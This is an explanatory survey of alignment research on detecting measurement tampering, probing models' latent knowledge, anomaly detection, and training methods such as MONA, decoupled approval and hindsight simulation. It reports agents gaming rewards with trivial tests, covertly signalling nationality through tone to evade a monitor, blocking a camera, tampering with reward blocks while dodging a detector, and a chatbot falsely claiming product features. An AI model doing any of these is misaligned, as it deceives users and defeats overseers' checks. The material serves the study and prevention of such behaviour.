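Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets in which every measurement can look good even when the outcome is bad. One dataset turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a diamond in it, and a "protector" and a "robber" then run commands that may change the list. Three measurements check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond, but the hardness measurement still passes because a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has rewritten the other two measurements so they always give the expected reading.

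| Dataset | Measurements | What stood in for the hidden truth |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | shine, hardness and printed contents | whether the diamond is still in the list |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | what GPT-4 predicts an auditor would find in three checks | GPT-4's answer on whether the company really has the money |
| Rewritten texts | whether the new text has three properties, such as a film reference | GPT-4's answer on whether the original text met a condition that triggers them |
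| Programs | whether the program passes each of 5 to 10 tests | whether the program is a known solution or a faulty one |

Each dataset has a *trusted set*, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted set*, where they sometimes don't. Among the 20,000 untrusted training examples in the diamond dataset, 40% are real successes and 10% are fakes. A detection method may use the measurements from both sets, but it has no labels showing which apparent successes in the untrusted set are fake.

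Roger and colleagues scored each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, they also trained a detector on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

Roger and colleagues first trained small language models to predict the measurements, including the faked ones. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. One probe was meant to detect tampering. Somebody who tries to fake three sensors may manage only two, so the readings contradict each other. The researchers trained the probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the readings looked good.

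This probe did best on the stories but stayed far below the near-perfect ceiling. Some simpler methods did worse than guessing there because they ranked the fakes above the real successes. On the rewritten texts, the tampering probe also beat the simple methods without coming near the ceiling. On the programs, no method beat the simplest ones. On the diamond dataset, four methods clearly beat the simple ones. Roger and colleagues write in their summary that these four came close to the ceiling, but they report in their detailed results that none did.

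The failures are hard to interpret. In the texts and programs, a failed attempt at tampering leaves no strong evidence, so the tampering probe had little to learn from. The models also predicted whether a program would pass all its tests with an AUROC of only 0.80, and a model that can't predict the measurements may not have inferred the truth behind them either. The successes are limited too, because nobody trained an AI to avoid detection.

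### Alice and Bob

In the tampering datasets, a probe may fail because the model never had the knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, reduced this problem by training models to give both right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These were trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when a Bob prompt asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model should say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, so it should say yes for Sydney and no for New York.

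The judge in this experiment can check only easy questions and sees only Alice's answers to them. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained their probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. On Alice's questions, the true answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. This is the same ambiguity as between an honest reporter and an evaluation simulator, but here the researchers could see whether the probes had learned to read the true answer or the model's answer.

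Most probes still tracked the truth. On the hard questions, a probe that follows Bob's answers gets an AUROC of 0.53, and one that follows Alice's gets 0.87. The best kind of probe got 0.79 in Bob's prompts, recovering about 75% of the gap between those scores. When probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the best ones recovered 89% of the gap.

Probes on the middle layers usually detected what was true, but those on later layers sometimes instead matched the output the model was about to give. Wu and colleagues' classifier for harmful outcomes also did best on the middle layers and worse on later ones.

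Mallen and colleagues also tested two methods that need almost no labels and look for a pattern in the activations that reverses when a statement is negated. Such methods could learn directly from questions that nobody can answer. Both recovered 54% of the gap when they used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% and 36% when they used all the questions. They were also fragile. For one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the questions cut their recovery from 67% and 59% to about −1% and 6%, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

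A probe that is sometimes wrong could still help a judge. Mallen and colleagues point out that it only has to make different mistakes from the model and the people who already check the answers.

### Is the diamond there for the normal reason?

A probe has to find the AI's version of a human concept, such as a diamond in a room. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, proposes a way to avoid this. It has four steps:

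1. Collect cases where the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the vault.
2. Explain, from the predictor's internal calculations, why it predicts a picture of a diamond in these cases.
3. When the predictor expects a good picture in a new case, test whether the same explanation still holds.
4. If it doesn't, flag the case, even if nobody can say what is wrong.

Suppose the predictor simulates physics. It predicts that the diamond will look the same in every frame because light reflects off atoms that stay in place. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the picture still looks the same, but now because the thief chose a matching copy, so the normal explanation fails. ARC argues that it fails even if the copy matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but the swap is a very large disturbance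 that happened to leave everything as it was.

More generally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output in case x, such as the probability it assigns to the diamond appearing safe. In the trusted cases, f varies around an average for certain reasons. For a new case x*, ARC wants to know how much of the difference between f(x*) and that average comes from the same reasons. An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs. This method would instead flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual.

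ARC also describes a toy version with two sensors on a grid. In every training example, the far sensor fires 200 steps after the near one because a single object travels between them. In a new case, two separate objects hit the sensors with the same delay. The readings are identical, so a detector can tell the two cases apart only by examining how the model arrived at those readings.

In 2022, ARC's proposal lacked an adequate definition of an explanation and a finished method for testing whether one applies to a new case. ARC expected that finding explanations for a large model would be hard, and thought there was a good chance it would be impossible.

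Other researchers have mostly skipped the explanation in their experiments and measured how far a new case lies from the trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues ran a probe on every layer and collected the outputs in a list x. From Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list μ and the matrix Σ, which records how much the outputs vary and how they vary together. Their anomaly score was the *Mahalanobis distance*, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), which is large when the outputs differ from the average in a way they normally don't. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

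Even an AUROC of 0.95 would mean many false alarms. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector that caught 90% of Bob's answers would also flag about 15% of Alice's. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would flag about 43% of them.

The 0.95 was probably too favourable as well. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that every trusted example contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by recognising that the name had changed. They replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for mistakes, and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted examples. For Mistral 7B, detection became easier only on a modular arithmetic dataset, and it became much harder on many others.

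They then tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors on three of the datasets.

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of Llama's low scores on other datasets arose because Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so the detectors had nothing to find. It had learned to do so on all three datasets in the table, so this doesn't explain its scores there. The population result is still hard to interpret, because the right answer was always yes in the trusted examples but always no for the correct-answer names in the test. A detector could easily mistake that change for an anomaly, or miss the anomaly because of it.

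Combining detectors may not help much. Those based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them. Detectors that estimated how each part of the network affected the answer agreed with them less (0.60), but simply adding the two kinds together didn't improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones. Detection was harder in the more capable of the two models. That would be worrying if it were a general trend, but two models are too few to establish one.

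These results show that measuring distance, the easy substitute for ARC's proposal, is unreliable even on simple questions. The results don't refute the proposal itself, because the detectors don't test explanations.

### Questioning a model's activations

A probe detects only what it was built to detect, so people who don't know what an AI is hiding may not know which probe to build. An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes activations and a plain-language question as input and answers in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which it must help the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identifies both the purpose of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

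Developers train the oracle on activations from text they already have, so they know the right answers. Some training questions are about conversations, and others are simple yes-or-no classifications. The oracle also has to predict the words that come before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that even narrowly trained oracles could often answer questions quite different from those in their training, and that adding more kinds of training tasks consistently improved them.

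A secret word is a convenient stand-in for hidden knowledge because researchers choose it and can recognise a correct answer, but it may be easy to extract. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a Taboo model whose secret word never appeared in its training data or prompt. Methods that examined the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its inputs and outputs. Success at Taboo is therefore weak evidence that an internal method can find something ordinary questioning would miss.

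*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies another problem with such tests. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. Suppose the agent in the mailing-group case had opened the membership list, and somebody asked an oracle whether the agent knew about the outsider. The oracle might recover the outside address from the activations and correctly answer yes, but a judge with the full transcript could have read the same address. An oracle is more useful when it can report something the model has worked out that no text states, and a high score on questions with answers in the text doesn't show that it can.

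The paper proposes several changes, including better training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions at once. It suggests that improving the exercise in which the oracle predicts the surrounding text would probably help more. That exercise needs no human labels, so developers can scale it up easily, but it also trains the oracle to reconstruct text.

In *Split Personality Training* (2026), developers train a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of using a separate oracle. This persona has direct access to the model's internal states. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own calculations better than other models can explain them. But because the persona is part of the same network, it could share the habits that made the original answers unreliable.

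Both approaches still train a reporter on questions with known answers. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who are right throughout training applies to feedback on the reporter's answers. Access to activations doesn't by itself determine how the reporter will answer questions outside that training, but it could help if translating the activations is easier to learn than simulating the people who wrote the labels.

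### Do actions reveal more than reports?

People outside an AI company usually can't see a model's activations, but they can compare what the model says with what it does. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are, so its reports look accurate. But when someone asks it for a diagnosis, it calls 40 patients ill. Of those, 24 are ill, compared with 6 of the other 60. Its decisions separate a group with a 60% risk from one with a 10% risk, so it was using information its reports left out.

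Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a test. Let p be the reported probability of illness, a the model's decision and Y whether the patient is ill. If the report contains everything relevant that the model used, then

P(Y | p, a) = P(Y | p)

so the decision should not help anyone predict the illness once they know the report. The test makes no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

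They applied it to four medical tasks, two with real patient records and two with cases generated from an expert's probability model. In separate sessions, the models estimated the probability of illness and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of task and model failed the test, but most failures were small. On average, adding the model's decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. In four of the 16 combinations, the statistical test found a link but adding the decision didn't improve the prediction.

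A second test checked whether the models' decisions shifted towards a diagnosis of illness, or at least in one consistent direction, as the reported probability rose. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model is honest because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and make its decisions match those false reports.

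In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) mainly ask whether a single number can account for many different answers. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-point scale and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

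They assumed that each model had a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. The chance that it says yes to decision j is then

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z/(1 − z)) and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They estimated α and β for every decision from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Less capable models were much less predictable.

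For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the full set of answers. For example, if all the other answers together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, which is 40 points above guessing, the stated probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. For weak models, the stated probability was a considerably worse summary.

The best models also responded more consistently to different wordings of the same instruction. Someone can tell a model to act when the probability exceeds one third, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can win two points or lose one by acting. All three imply the same threshold. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet, while the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little difference.

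It also matters which copy of the model is questioned. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and repeatedly asked for probabilities after each line of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning came before the question. A judge who wants to know what an agent believed when it acted should therefore question it in the same session, with its reasoning intact, because a fresh copy may reach a different view.

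These results are encouraging for a judge who simply asks a capable model what it believes. But "predictive power" here means power to predict the model's own behaviour, so a model can score well while being wrong about the world. Neither study reproduced the situation in the vault, where a model is trained to please an evaluator who can be fooled.

### Labels for better and worse evaluators

Harris and colleagues trained models on flawed rewards. Their method, Evaluation-Conditioned Training, describes the evaluator in each prompt and doesn't examine activations. The table compares the method with three alternatives on the team's arithmetic and political tests.

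| Model | Wrongly agreed with the user's sum | Even-handed political answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 82.0% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 64.8% |

Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, so the improvement came from their content, not from the extra text. In the arithmetic test, the method also improved on the original model, which already agreed with nearly half of the wrong sums. Three of the nine runs failed, and in those the model kept the original's habit of agreeing.

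In the political test, the descriptions undid less than half of the damage from the slanted articles. The original model was more even-handed but refused more often (8.7% of responses versus 0.5%). Harris and colleagues warn that the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have favoured writing from a related model, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training articles.

One-digit sums stood in for the knowledge that an evaluator lacks. The model could almost certainly solve them, so training only had to stop it from deferring to the user.

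### The experimenters know the answers

Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers rarely test these methods on questions that experts can't answer, because nobody could tell whether a method had worked. Researchers instead choose questions they can answer and keep the answers from the method.

The true labels can still influence the results. Roger and colleagues used them to decide which detection methods to feature in their main results. The two probing methods that need almost no labels find a line in the activations with "true" at one end and "false" at the other, but they don't identify which end is which, so Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to decide. In medicine, the test by Yamin and colleagues requires knowing which patients were really ill. A developer with no true labels would have to make these choices blindly.

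An AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold at which a detector should flag a case. If the threshold is set on easy, trusted cases, the detector might flag every hard case just because it is hard, and without labels nobody could distinguish these false alarms from correct flags.

Comparing results on easy and hard questions gives some idea of how well a probe might work beyond what people can check. The best recovery fell from 89% to 75% on the harder questions, even though these were still about sums, cities and product reviews. We can only guess how much further it would fall for a plan that no expert understands.

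A more basic problem with using known answers is that, on every question in these tests, the truth is also what a well-informed person would say. A probe that had learned to read the opinion of well-informed people, instead of the model's own best belief, would have received the same scores. The two kinds of probe would give different answers only where well-informed people are wrong, which is where a judge most needs the model's knowledge.

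## Should training reward the expected result or the observed one?

Developers who can't reliably read an AI's beliefs can still choose what to reward. They can use *foresight approval*, where a judge scores an action by the effects the judge expects it to have, or *hindsight feedback*, where the judge scores the action after seeing its real or simulated effects.

In the cold store, a judge who reads the proposal "silence the alarm" beforehand will probably reject it, while a judge who checks the panel afterward will reward it. But the first judge may also reject an unfamiliar repair, even if the next day's temperature readings would have shown that it kept the food cold.

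### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*. It estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the target as how good the operator would consider the action "upon reflection". Because the agent acts on its own estimate, the overseer doesn't have to rate every action.

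The overseer's ratings depend on the consequences they expect, so the agent can still work towards long-term goals. But it takes a step only if it expects the overseer to see the point of it, like a grandmaster whose moves a beginner has to approve. Christiano accepted this limit partly because he expected such an agent's failures to be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may work against its users and hide the mistake. He hoped to start with simple agents and overseers and make both more capable together.

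The rating scale also affects which action the agent chooses. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If crossing a bridge that collapses were rated −1,000 instead, the expected rating for crossing would be about −9, and the agent would take the detour.

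Turner's objection to agents that seek high ratings still applies, because a wide search may find an action whose description misleads the overseer. Christiano also says little in his proposal about how to train such an agent.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method based on a similar idea. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to pay off.

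Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. In state sᵢ, it favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

where r is the reward, the sum covers all later steps j, and γ is a number up to 1 that can reduce the weight of distant rewards. MONA removes the sum and adds the overseer's approval:

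r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward is often zero for an intermediate step because the step hasn't achieved the outcome yet. All the guidance then comes from the overseer's approval, r_A.

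Training follows these steps:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer scores it for its immediate result and its expected usefulness, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that action using only this score.
4. The agent continues, and the overseer scores its next action in the same way.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough, because it fails some of them, or 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 1.5 and 1.9, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA leaves out the program's later score when it rewards the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9.

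If the overseer gives thorough tests a bonus of even 0.05, MONA reinforces them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the bonus would have to exceed 0.4 to outweigh the later reward. Rough foresight can be enough partly because the overseer only has to rank the available actions correctly, without knowing how much an agent could gain later by exploiting a bad one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result with causal influence diagrams. At each step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the current and all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

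### Three tests of MONA

The first experiment used the programming task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. A language model scored the agent's tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. Both methods used the same scores for each step, and each had ten runs.

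In the second test, an agent rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent had a strong reason to cheat because, in the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed more doubt about identical finances when the applicant was English. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's score barely changed. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

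In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the nationality. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention it, so removing the penalty would probably not have solved the problem.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, took place on a small grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The episode ended when a camera detected a box falling in. The intended solution was to push in one box, but the agent could earn a second point by blocking the camera with one box before pushing both into the hole. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

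These tests show that MONA can remove an incentive in tasks researchers built around it. They are weaker evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the programming model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for training to improve it. In early versions of that test, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced safe behaviour. The language-model tasks also had only two steps.

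### How good does the foresight have to be?

The overseer's scores were crude in both language-model experiments. In one, they ignored whether the tests covered the problem, and in the other they considered little except nationality. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers varied the quality of the foresight directly by adding random noise to the approval. More noise made the fully short-sighted agent less likely to finish the task, but letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without hacking.

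Planning further ahead makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunities to cheat. The researchers could see on the grid which planning distance led the agent to block the camera. A developer whose judge can't recognise cheating wouldn't know when the agent was planning too far ahead.

Whether the approval is independent may matter more than how precise it is. In another version of the loan test, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the score of its decision as approval. The agent soon learned again to suggest the nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the hints. Short-sighted training didn't help, because the immediate reward now included the later result.

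Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to set the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can use only plans the overseer could complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer still has to see why the action helps |
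| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulation, and scores the result | The agent may lead the overseer to complete a hack by accident |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and scores the result | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulation |
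| Lets the agent finish in the real world and scores the result | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that rewarding an action for its predicted usefulness will be the right choice in many cases. This lets the agent do things that the overseer couldn't have planned but can recognise as good. It still excludes ideas like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players until later in the match. Because of this limitation, they don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggest improving monitoring first.

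MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating in a single step. In the programming test, the agent could write a program that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent a model from pursuing long schemes for reasons it learned elsewhere, although experiments showed that it could remove an existing habit of blocking the camera. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. For an AI with dangerous abilities, even one message or command might be too large a step.

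### Learned approval in 2026

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the released data from the grid experiment and tried replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the original results, but the training was not independently repeated to produce them.

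With a learned overseer, Heath's best agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training ran for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

The learned overseer subtracted the estimated probability of cheating from the estimated probability of intended behaviour. Training it required labelled examples of cheating. MONA is supposed to help when the overseer can't recognise cheating, so even a successful agent in this experiment wouldn't show whether MONA works in that situation.

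### Separating the score from the action

A MONA agent can still gain by tampering with the approval for its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy in which the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer to rate the other, k. Training then uses the rating to make k more or less likely, whatever happened when the agent took a.

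Suppose an agent can do its job, which deserves a rating of 1, or hack the rating system, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the agent is rated on the action it takes, hacking earns 10 and the job earns 1. Now suppose the ratings are decoupled, so the action rated is chosen independently of the action taken, and the agent hacks half the time. The extra 10 points then go equally often to both actions, so the job averages 6, hacking averages 5, and training favours the job.

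In symbols, let δ(s, k) be the correct approval for k in state s, and c(s′) the amount that tampering adds in the next state s′. The update to the policy's parameters θ is

θ ← θ + α[δ(s, k) + c(s′)]∇ ln π(k | s)

where α sets the size of the update, π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇ ln π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average effect of tampering is E[c(s′)] × E[∇ ln π(k | s)]. The second factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1. Tampering therefore adds noise to the training but doesn't push it in any direction on average.

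This guarantee requires that the overseer's approval correctly reflect the long-term value of each action and that tampering add the same amount to every action's rating. Uesato and colleagues consider the second condition too strong for many real situations. They call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the rating only when the overseer is asked about that same action.

Suppose that hacking, in the example, adds 10 points to ratings of hacking and leaves other ratings unchanged. If the agent hacks with probability p, hacking receives an average rating of 10p and the job receives 1. Training then favours the job when p is below 10% and hacking when p is above 10%. Decoupling can therefore stop a rare behaviour from becoming common, but it may reinforce one that is already common.

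Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks that the agent could move. Each agent used either *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action, or *policy gradients*, which directly adjust the probability of each action.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
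|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone removed most of the tampering, because a short-sighted agent moved the blocks only if it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering for Q-learning agents and cut it by two thirds for policy-gradient agents. Even with secure rewards, 6% of episodes counted as tampering, so the agents probably moved some blocks by accident.

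The tampering detector had identified nearly all tampering by an earlier agent. Once training included the detector, the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it had much better foresight than most human overseers would. People would also have to rate actions the agent didn't take, whose results they could never see. Decoupling doesn't help if the description of k misleads the overseer, because the approval is then wrong even without tampering.

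### Letting people see the consequences

People often can't tell whether advice is good until they act on it. A shopper may give a helpful-sounding chatbot a high rating, then find that the television it recommended lacks a promised feature. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding immediate satisfaction encourages a chatbot to raise false hopes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation.

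Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and rated the chatbot. The researchers used these ratings to train smaller Llama models.

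They measured the real benefit to customers separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product was $400 scored 0.8.

With ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction and real benefit both rose, and the chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

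Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Average result | RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
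| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have missed the later differences, which were large and statistically significant. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used replies written in advance. The outcome was also unusually clear, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. Advice about a career or an investment can take years to prove good or bad, and luck may matter as much as the advice.

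The chatbots trained only on shopping also differed on other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score for avoiding false information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight simulation. The rate of sycophancy varied less. It was 68.5% before training, 70.0% after RLHF and 66.7% after hindsight simulation.

These results are compatible with MONA's. RLHF on single replies already resembles MONA, since people approve a reply without seeing what it leads to. A false claim about a television misleads them in one step, and MONA wasn't meant to prevent single-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about Liang's work, and prefer to deal with such deception by improving the overseer.

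### Can an AI exploit a simulation it can't change?

Liang and colleagues claim that an AI has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, even if the simulator makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the AI told the user. This is mostly convincing for shopping advice. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says, so the simulator can work out the relevant facts without reading the conversation. The chatbot affects the outcome only through the customer's choice.

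But the chatbot can still benefit from mistakes it didn't cause. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that a cheap television will last ten years, when it usually breaks after two. Evaluators will see happy customers in the simulation and reward the chatbot for recommending the television. Training would then favour whichever products the simulator overrates. Similarly, the agent in the loan test couldn't alter the frozen model, but it learned which wording would lead the model to the rewarded decision.

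The claim is harder to defend for an agent that acts directly on the world. If the agent silences an alarm, a simulation of what happens next has to include that action, so the simulated outcome depends on the AI's output. An accurate simulation of the control panel would then show a normal reading, and an evaluator who saw only the panel would approve. Simulating the temperature of the food would reveal the problem, but only if the simulator predicts it correctly and somebody decides to show it to the evaluator.

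The independence could also fail if the AI and the simulator are the same network. In some experiments, Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own model as the simulator. Training a shared network may also change the simulations, but using a frozen copy as the simulator would avoid this. Even then, evaluators who read the conversation alongside the outcome might accept excuses the chatbot had prepared for a bad result.

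The claim therefore holds in a narrow case, where a fixed simulator predicts the relevant facts without using the AI's output. It doesn't rule out an AI exploiting the simulator.

### Does scoring each step help?

*Process supervision* scores the steps of a task, while *outcome supervision* scores only the final result. A step's score can come from later results rather than foresight. For example, a developer can score a step in a math problem by having a model finish the problem from that step several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such scores from MONA because they let outcomes influence the approval.

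Step scores also don't prevent multi-step cheating if training adds them up over the whole task. The ordinary agents in the programming and loan tests received the same step scores as the MONA agents but still learned to cheat.

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), found a different weakness when it trained a model on conversations in which a reward model scored every reply. The scores kept rising, but performance on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell. The model learned habits such as asking several questions at once, and some of these habits also appeared when it was trained on single replies. MONA probably wouldn't have removed them, because a single reply was enough to exploit the reward model.

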